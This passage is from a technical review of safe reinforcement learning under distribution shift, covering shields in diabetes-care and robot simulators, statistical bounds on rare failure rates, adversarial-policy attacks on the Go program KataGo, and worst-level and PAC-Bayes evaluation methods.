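Two simple additions made catastrophes considerably less frequent, even with very few training grids. The first was an ensemble that acts on the average value estimates of nine networks trained from different seeds. The second was a blocker, a separate network that estimates the probability that an action leads straight into lava. It learns from the actions the agent took in training, each labelled with whether a catastrophe followed. During the test, if this probability is above a threshold for the agent's preferred action, the agent moves on to its next choice. If no action passes, the episode ends. In one example, only one of the nine networks gave the highest value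 to stepping left into the lava, and either addition would have prevented the step.

With more than 100 training grids, an agent with a blocker had fewer catastrophes than plain DQN but also reached fewer goals, possibly because the blocker rejected too many harmless actions.

Kenton and colleagues then tried a simplified CoinRun in which lava was the only obstacle. They trained five PPO agents on each of four sets of levels, with 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels per set. Combining the five agents, by majority vote or by averaging their preferences, slightly improved results with 10 training levels but did not significantly reduce catastrophes overall. Agents trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did worse than the plain agents.

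Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to danger being immediate in the grid but delayed in CoinRun. In the grid, a step into lava is a single bad action, which the other networks can outvote at the last moment. In CoinRun, the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, and nothing it does in mid-air can save it. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in learning algorithm, network type and ensemble size. The CoinRun comparison also didn't include a blocker, though they note that a blocker stops only actions that cause immediate harm.

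A further experiment supports the explanation. Instead of changing the agent's actions, Kenton and colleagues used the five value estimates to predict catastrophes, so that the agent could call a human for help. Their warning score combines the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the five estimates:

U = αμ + βσ

They tested it on one episode in each of 1,000 new levels. Including the standard deviation improved predictions one step ahead for agents trained on 10 levels. It helped less when predicting ten steps ahead or when agents had trained on more levels. Catastrophes were also much easier to predict one step ahead than ten. This limits the warning's practical value, because the agent is already falling one step before it reaches the lava.

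### One training patient, nine new ones

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight safe RL algorithms in a simulator of diabetes care. Every five simulated minutes, the policy receives a glucose reading and other information, such as the insulin still active in the body, and can recommend insulin or a meal. The policy does not receive the patient's insulin sensitivity or rate of absorption.

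The simulator has ten virtual patients in each of three age groups. Each can have type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, or type 2 without one, which makes nine groups. For each group, Kwon, Lamp and Feng used every algorithm to train a policy on patient 1 alone, then tested the frozen policy on patients 2 to 10. They measured the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and a risk index that penalizes dangerous lows and highs.

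| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
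| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

For CPO, time outside the safe range rose from about 3 hours a day to 5.6. The study's example safety requirements are a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. Every algorithm except PCPO met both requirements on the training patients, but none met either on the new patients.

PCPO did slightly better on new patients than on the patients it was trained on, so a ranking by generalization gap would put it first. But it kept glucose in range little more than a third of the time in either group, which the study attributes to failed training.

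During training, the algorithms had to keep a cost, which combines the danger of the current glucose level with other terms, within a budget of 100 per simulated day. For the test, the table lists clinical outcomes instead of this cost. Those outcomes matter more to a patient, but they don't directly show whether, or how often, the policies exceeded their budget.

### Is a new patient a distribution shift?

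Kwon, Lamp and Feng call the new patients out of distribution. This is technically correct, because training used only patient 1 and the test used the other nine. But all ten patients in an age group come from the same simulated cohort. If patient 1 is typical of that cohort, the test resembles training on one CoinRun level and testing on nine others from the same generator. Part of the drop may then come from learning from a single example rather than from a change in the population.

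Training on several patients would help separate these explanations. If policies trained on patients 1 to 5 did nearly as well on patients 6 to 10 as on their training patients, the original drop would mostly be due to the small training set. Larger and more varied training sets improved generalization in *MetaDrive* (2021), a simulator that generates road scenes, which suggests they could help here too. Training on many adults and testing on children, whose bodies differ systematically, would create a clearer shift.

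Kwon, Lamp and Feng defend training on one patient by arguing that data from real patients are scarce, so a developer may have to train on very few. The result is relevant to that developer whatever the test is called. They also argue that using one patient keeps the policy from memorizing varied physiology and forces it to learn general dynamics. This second argument is less convincing, because the policy can earn full reward by fitting that patient's particular responses.

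Episodes were also longer in the test (seven days) than in training (one day). This probably doesn't explain the drop, because an appendix indicates that the training patients' scores also come from seven-day episodes.

The new patients may also be harder to treat. The study reports no policy trained on them for comparison, but the results with its safety filter provide partial evidence. On new patients with type 2 diabetes and a pump, the filter raised CPO's time in range from 81.5% to 95.1%, so much better control was possible. For type 1, the filter raised it from 80.8% to 85.5%, so it is more plausible that these patients are harder to treat.

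All of the study's results come from three training seeds, and its error margins reflect only the variation between those runs. The study defines the margins in an appendix as standard deviations across seeds after averaging over patients. The figure for FOCOPS on new patients is 75.4% with a margin of 0.4 points, so the three runs had nearly the same average. The margin doesn't measure how much outcomes differ between patients, or how the results would have changed if patient 4 had been the one used for training. The entry for CRPO with the filter has a margin of exactly zero, which suggests that it rests on fewer than three separate runs.

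### Filtering actions at test time

A safety filter of this kind, usually called a shield, checks a policy's actions while it is running. A simple shield replaces each unsafe action with a fixed fallback, which is one of the baselines in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study on the safety gridworlds. The diabetes shield works by forecasting:

1. It takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most likely and pairs each with every possible meal size.
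2. For each pair, a neural network forecasts the patient's glucose over a period of up to two hours. The network adjusts to the individual using that patient's recent readings.
3. If the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold, the shield makes the action much less likely.
4. If current glucose is below 60, the shield skips the forecast, pushes the policy to recommend carbohydrates and discourages insulin.

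The gains were largest for type 2 diabetes with a pump, where time in range rose by 13.5 points for CPO and 14.2 for PPO-Lag. The average gain for type 1 was smaller, and CUP and PCPO got very slightly worse. The shield can only choose among actions the policy proposes, so it did little for PCPO. For type 2 without a pump, time in range rose with every algorithm, but glucose fluctuated more with PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag. Kwon, Lamp and Feng attribute the extra fluctuation to emergency meals, which raise glucose suddenly.

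They compared the forecasting shield with one that follows fixed rules, such as withholding insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. For CPO in type 1 diabetes, the fixed rules reduced the rate of low glucose from 12.4% to 1.8% but raised the rate of high glucose from 0.3% to 7.1%. The forecasting shield reduced low glucose to 5.5% and high glucose to 0.2%. Its risk index was better, but its rate of low glucose was about three times that of the fixed rules. Someone who considers low glucose the catastrophic outcome could reasonably prefer the fixed rules.

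The forecasting shield's theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the forecast period. If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays above 70 + ε, true glucose stays above 70 during that period with probability at least 1 − α. For example, if ε is 10, the forecast must stay above 80, so a forecast that is at most 10 too high still means true glucose is above 70.

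This depends on whether the forecasts are that accurate for new patients. Kwon, Lamp and Feng chose a margin of 10 because it is about twice the predictor's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL. But in a separate analysis of unseen test data, the average error exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups, and it was 30 for children with type 1 diabetes. Those averages don't determine α, because they include underestimates, which cannot cause this kind of failure, but they make it doubtful that α is small in those groups. Kwon, Lamp and Feng also don't specify whether any of the predictor's training data came from the test patients. If some did, the change was smaller for the predictor than for the policy.

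The tested shield is also weaker than the one in the theorem. It makes a flagged action less likely but does not forbid it. At the mildest setting, the penalty divides the action's odds by about 150. The shield makes no forecast for doses outside the shortlist. It also stops forecasting while glucose is between 60 and 80, to avoid repeated unnecessary corrections. The theorem therefore does not apply when a patient is close to danger.

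In the main tests, simulated patients followed the policy's recommendations whenever the simulator's safety rules allowed. Kwon, Lamp and Feng also tested simulated patients who accepted only half of the recommendations. The shield's gain in time in range fell from 5.6 to 5.0 points for PPO-Lag, and from 9.2 to 2.9 for CRPO. At each acceptance level, they reported results for the penalty strength that gave the best time in range, so these gains are probably somewhat too high.

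### Hidden changes in physics

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) tested a shield on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which small robots move among hazards. Gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction varied between episodes. These parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training and from 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in the test, so every test value was outside the training range. The test also added obstacles. Testing the new physics and the new obstacles separately would have shown which caused more violations.

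The shield estimates the current physics from the robot's recent movements and predicts where each candidate action would take the robot. It adds a safety margin that grows when recent predictions have been inaccurate, then chooses among the actions that still keep clear of hazards. If there are none, it takes the action with the best safety score. Combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, the shield consistently balanced reward and violations well in the shifted tests. CPO and another cautious method also had few violations, but they earned little reward. The shield increased running time by 5% to 45%.

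Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues gave the competing methods the true physical parameters, which they describe as an upper limit for any method that has to infer them. That limit may not hold in the shifted test, because a network trained only on friction values up to 1.7 may respond badly to an input of 2.5, even though the value is correct.

Their theorem bounds the long-run share of steps with a violation:

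violation rate ≤ δ + ε(1 − δ)

Here δ, the probability that a prediction misses by more than the safety margin, is set at 2% in the experiments. The value of ε depends on how often the shield can find a safe action. If it always can, ε is 0 and the bound is 2%. If ε is 0.1, the bound is 11.8%, and if ε is 1, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. More obstacles can leave fewer safe actions, so the shift can weaken the bound even when the predictions remain accurate.

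*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) measured catastrophes at increasing distances from the training range. In one task, a simulated car had to turn right without touching the edge of the road. The car's width varied from 0.05 to 0.1 in training and reached 0.2 in the test. A wider car touches the edge from positions that are safe for a narrow one, so this shift changed which states were catastrophic.

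CARL trains an ensemble of models to predict the car's movement and the chance of a catastrophe, then avoids plans that the models predict are risky. With the widest car, it was the only method that completed the turn, and it hit the edge much less often than the others, most of which did so in nearly every episode. Its caution slightly lowered its reward at widths seen in training. In a pole-balancing task, nearly every method had a catastrophe in every episode once the pole was about twice as long as any in training, though CARL delayed it. All these agents continued learning for ten episodes in the new environment, so the results measure accidents during adaptation and don't establish whether a frozen policy is safe from the start.

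### Adding simulator error to the cost

Shields act during deployment. SPiDR, the method that stayed within the cost budget in 84% of the shifted drawer-opening episodes described earlier, instead makes training more cautious. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, start from the problem that ordinary domain randomization limits only the average cost over the randomized simulators. The real robot may resemble one of the simulators where the cost is high, or none of them. Under certain assumptions, they prove that

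real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average mismatch

The mismatch is the distance between the simulator's predicted next state and the real one, averaged over the situations the policy meets in simulation. L measures how sharply expected future cost can change between nearby states, and γ is the discount factor, which sets the weight of later costs. With γ at 0.99, the multiplier is 99L. Small errors in each step can therefore add up to a large error in cost, so a policy needs to stay far enough under its cost budget to cover that error.

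Nobody can calculate the mismatch without data from the real robot. SPiDR estimates it by running the same state and action through several simulators with different physical parameters and measuring the variance of their predictions. It adds this variance, multiplied by a constant λ, to the cost of the step. The policy then learns to avoid movements whose outcome depends strongly on the unknown physics, such as those that make a legged robot stumble. The rest of the training procedure stays the same.

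As and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the budget with a large enough penalty also meets it on the real robot, though the guarantee covers only expected cost. On two real robotic platforms, SPiDR met its constraints without any training on the robots and performed at least as well as standard domain randomization. These results are direct evidence of transfer for those robots and tasks. A larger penalty gives more protection but may also keep the robot from making movements that are safe in reality. If the penalty is too large, no policy can meet the budget.

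The weak point is using disagreement between simulators to estimate their mismatch with the real environment. This disagreement is most useful, according to As and colleagues, when the real environment is close to the simulated ones. If every simulator omits the same motor delay, their predictions can agree closely and all be wrong. The penalty would then be near zero, and the policy could stay within its budget in every simulator but exceed it on the robot.

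## How much testing does a claim about rare failures need?

A claim that a robot is safe is often a claim that some accident is rare, and the evidence is often a series of tests in which it never happened. Suppose a frozen policy fails in a share F of episodes, and a tester plays n independent episodes, each on a newly drawn level. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − F)ⁿ. If F were high enough to push this chance below 5%, a clean series would be surprising, so the tester can rule out such values at 95% confidence. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that remains possible:

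F ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean tests in a row | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Chen and colleagues ran each policy for 20 episodes in each perturbed setting. That suits a comparison of average scores, but a policy that fails in one episode out of eight would still have about a 7% chance of completing all 20 without a failure.

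For rare failures, this bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's inequality. After 10,000 levels without a failure, it limits the failure rate to 0.03%, while Hoeffding's inequality leaves a margin of 1.4 percentage points. A single failure in n levels raises the limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so the test is still useful. Repairing the policy and starting again is riskier, because a flawed version can pass by chance. A version that fails on average once in 1,000 episodes has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 in a row. If a developer tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

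*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that its car is worth deploying. At 95% confidence, the formula requires 300 million miles without an accident.

The formula assumes independent tests, so thousands of episodes clustered on a few levels provide much less evidence than the same number of independent episodes. For a claim about a training algorithm, each training run counts as one test. Suppose five runs each produce a policy that completes 3,000 levels without a failure. The upper limit on each policy's failure rate is 0.1%, but up to 45% of future runs could still produce a policy that fails the same test. Pooling the 15,000 episodes doesn't lower that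 45%. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 runs whose policies all pass, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

### Carrying the bound to another distribution

A bound measured on one distribution of levels can sometimes carry over to another. Suppose the test draws levels from p(c), deployment draws them from q(c), and no level is more than w times as likely in deployment as in the test. The policy's failure rate f(c) on each level stays the same, so

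F(q) = Σ q(c) f(c) ≤ Σ w p(c) f(c) = w F(p)

If no level is more than w times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure rate can rise at most w-fold. After 3,000 test levels without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% for the test distribution and 1% for any deployment with w = 10. Lowering the deployment limit to 0.1% would take 30,000 test levels without a failure.

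The worst case can occur. Putting the lava at the centre of the grid half the time, instead of one time in nine, gives w = 4.5, and the policy that fails only when the lava is there fails exactly 4.5 times as often.

Small changes in several factors can combine to produce a large w. If seven factors vary independently and deployment can double the frequency of one value of each, w is 2⁷, or 128. The upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 levels without a failure is then about 13%.

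If deployment includes a level that the test generator never makes, such as one with lava on the edge of the grid, then p(c) is zero for that level, no finite w exists, and the bound does not apply. The ratio can also grow without limit when both distributions cover the same values. This happens in the tail if a sensor's error follows a bell curve and deployment shifts that curve to one side.

A developer can recover a weaker bound by limiting how often the troublesome levels occur. If levels that break the limit w make up at most a share η of deployment, then

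F(q) ≤ w F(p) + η

This counts every such level as a failure. With w = 10, η = 2% and 3,000 levels without a failure, the limit is 3%. Both w and η describe the deployment, so the developer has to get them from records of the places where the robot will work, or from a rule that keeps the robot out of other places.

### Searching for failures

A tester can skip most uneventful episodes by choosing conditions in which the policy is likely to fail. But a good policy fails too rarely to provide many examples to learn from. Uesato and colleagues took their examples from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. They trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To find a failure of the finished agent, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated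 this until the agent failed.

They tested five agents in each of two simulators. In one, a car had to follow a randomly generated track without hitting a wall. In the other, a humanoid had to stay standing from a random starting pose. The figures are for the median agent:

| | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a crash | 1,000 | 5 |
| Episodes to find a fall | 110,000 | 33 |
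| Time to find a crash | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Time to find a fall | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for the car and 70 minutes for the humanoid. The humanoid itself had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of showing at least one fall, and 30,000 random episodes would include no falls about three-quarters of the time.

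Finding a fall in 33 episodes doesn't mean the humanoid falls once in 33. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues sampled risky conditions more often and used weights to correct for this. If the tester picks a starting pose 100 times as often as the simulator would, each fall from that pose counts as one hundredth of a fall. The estimate is correct on average as long as every condition that can lead to a failure could be picked. With this method, getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% reliability took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

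The weighted estimate also helped choose between policies. Among 50 saved versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed in a long random test, so the test could not rank them. The failure predictor identified the weak ones and led to a choice that was more than three times as reliable.

The method relies on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. If the agent has a new weakness, the predictor may give the relevant conditions a low failure probability, and a failure rate estimated from a limited number of episodes will then often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. Their search used only starting conditions that the simulator could produce anyway, so it greatly reduces the testing needed on the training distribution but doesn't test the agent under a shift.

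### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and with enough search it is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo. Each opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network on any position but could not see the weights.

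The first opponent took 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and beat the version without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. The researchers then blocked this tactic with a fixed rule and trained a second opponent, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. This one lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. Both opponents lose to human amateurs, but the second won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

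The rules of Go were the same in training and in the attack, but for KataGo the opponent is part of the transition dynamics, and this opponent led it to positions that almost never arose in self-play. The weight ratio w was so large that millions of good games gave no useful limit on the failure rate. The same attack beat other superhuman programs without further training, so comparing independently trained programs would not have revealed the fault either.

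Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already begun to start a small share of training games from positions with ring-shaped groups. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained in turn, and built a new program on a transformer, a different type of network. They then trained an attacker against each defended program. The table shows how often the attacker won when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move:

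| Defence | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Training on ring-shaped positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All three attackers used variants of the ring attack. Humans see little difference between the variants and can defend against all of them about equally easily. Another attacker found a new trick that made a 2023 version of KataGo give away two stones for no reason. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

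The nine-round defender's record against the attackers it had trained against was misleading. With enough search, it beat all nine, usually losing only a few percent of games. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. More search helped but did not reliably solve the problem. The new attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 positions, while the last of the nine original attackers still won 42% at 65,536.

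Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population of opponents might work better. Experiments in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partially support this idea. Two such methods, League and PSRO, generally produced policies that were harder to exploit than one pretrained without an opponent. But each policy, once fixed, eventually lost more than half its games to a new opponent trained against it.

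KataGo's ordinary play remains extremely strong. In July 2026, the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against it with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won the third by 11.5 points, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026).

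A month later the Go champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to play badly, and that one specialist can do so even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. 网易's *柯洁：人类能赢围棋AI了！* (2026), a user's post on a Chinese news site, adds that this specialist's wins were against older versions of KataGo and another program. So the remark is weak evidence about the newest networks, although it fits the earlier experiments.

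### Sampling and searching support different claims

Testing a policy on random samples from one distribution can provide an estimated upper bound on how often it fails under that distribution. A search can prove that a failure exists, but it doesn't show how often the failure would occur unless the tester knows how likely each condition was to be selected. The 97% win rate against KataGo measures how often KataGo loses, but only in games against that adversary.

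How much a discovered failure matters depends on whether someone can cause it deliberately. An opponent in a game, or someone trying to make a delivery robot stop, can repeat a trick that works, so its rarity in ordinary use offers little protection. When a failure depends on conditions nobody controls, such as wind and motor wear, its rarity matters more. An operator may reasonably accept the risk of a fall that requires a combination of events seen once in ten million episodes, but needs an estimate of the rate to decide.

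Finding no failures is harder to interpret after a search than after random sampling. The 3/n formula doesn't apply, because the tested conditions aren't a random sample from the distribution in the claim. In one of Uesato and colleagues' tests, the search reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. One humanoid agent didn't fall under any of them. But with the failure predictor, finding a fall took an average of 56 episodes or fewer for each of the five agents.

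A search that finds no failures is more convincing if the same method, with the same budget, finds known faults in comparable policies. Running several different searches also helps. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a less compute-intensive method called MADRID, which looks for diverse situations in which a policy does badly. It doesn't need to train an opponent, and it works with any type of agent.

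### Scores on the worst levels

In unsupervised environment design, a program chooses the levels an agent practises on. Researchers in this field have developed scores that fall between average performance and a search for the worst case. Choosing the levels with the lowest return would favour impossible ones, so many methods use regret, the gap between the best attainable return on a level and the agent's own. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) aimed to find the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible.

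A minimax regret policy has a guaranteed limit on its regret for every level the generator can make, however unlikely. But the limit can be loose. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that if there is one level where every policy has high regret, the agent may do equally badly on all the others and stay within the limit. The generator then keeps choosing levels where no improvement is possible, and learning stalls. Their refinement lets the agent continue improving on the remaining levels. The guarantee also holds only if training reaches a minimax regret policy, so in practice the trained policy still needs to be tested.

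*No Regrets* (2024) proposes testing a policy on the levels where it does worst. The tester runs the policy for 10 episodes on each of 10,000 random solvable levels and selects the α percent with the lowest success rates. The tester then runs the policy on those levels again and reports the average success rate from the new episodes. This average over the tail of the distribution is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

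The second round is necessary because some levels score poorly only by chance. Suppose a policy has a 90% chance of success on every level. After 10 episodes on each of 10,000 levels, the worst 1% would show an average success rate of about 58%. Replaying those levels would give about 90%, the correct answer. Even with a second round, if levels do differ in difficulty, the reported score will tend to be somewhat too high, because ten episodes are too few to identify exactly the hardest levels.

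A tail average gives the highest failure rate a policy can have under a limit on the weight ratio. If no level is more than 10 times as likely in deployment as in the test, the worst deployment puts all its weight on the 10% of levels where the policy fails most, and the failure rate is the average over those levels. If a policy fails in 1% of episodes on every level, reweighting can't raise its failure rate at all. If it always fails on 1% of levels and never on the others, the rate can rise to 10%. Both policies have the same average failure rate in the test, so the simple bound w F(p) gives 10% for both.

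Testing policies on the worst levels can change how methods compare. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) applied this test to policies from 10 training seeds per method. In two environments, the results roughly matched those of its other tests. But in Minigrid, a family of small grid worlds where regret can be calculated, the version of its method that trained on high-regret levels did far better on the worst levels than any alternative.

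These scores still cover only levels from the test generator. Excluding unsolvable levels also makes less sense when measuring safety than when measuring performance, because a robot that can't reach its goal can still stop safely. If it crashes instead, the tester should count the crash as a failure.

### Formal guarantees for new levels

PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", give a guarantee from the training levels themselves. Before seeing any levels, the developer fixes a probability distribution P₀ over policies, for example by adding random noise to a set of initial weights. Training on n levels then produces a new distribution P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

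F(P) ≤ F̂(P) + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

F̂(P) is the average failure rate of policies drawn from P on the training levels, and F(P) is their average failure rate on new levels. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved the distribution. With 1,000 levels, a KL of 20 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 12 percentage points. If the policies never failed on the training levels, a tighter version of the bound limits F(P) to 2.7%.

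For comparison, a test on 1,000 held-out levels with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.3%. PAC-Bayes needs no separate test levels, which is useful when each level is a real building or patient. But its guarantee is for policies drawn at random from P, so it doesn't cover a single fixed network that a developer takes from P and deploys. The guarantee also requires the training levels to be independent draws from the distribution used in deployment. A distribution shift violates this assumption, and so does a program that picks training levels in response to the agent's weaknesses.

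Conformal prediction can put a limit on the errors of almost any predictor. Suppose we have recorded t of a robot's prediction errors and want a limit that the next one will stay within with probability at least 1 − δ. We sort the recorded errors and take the one at position (t + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 errors and δ = 5%, this is the 95th smallest. The guarantee holds because the next error is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking. For very small δ, the method needs about as much data as random testing. For example, a limit that the next error has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding requires at least 9,999 recorded errors.

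The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If the robot recorded its errors on dry floors and then drives onto a wet one, the next error is likely to be among the largest, and the guarantee no longer holds. A shield's guarantee can fail for a new patient for the same reason. Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a shift, but only if the ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones is known and finite.

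Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues set their shield's safety margin adaptively, widening it after a miss and narrowing it slightly otherwise. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the long-run share of misses close to the target even when the physics changes, but it doesn't control when the misses occur. With a target of 2%, a robot could miss on each of the first 20 steps after the floor becomes wet and still meet the target over 1,000 steps.
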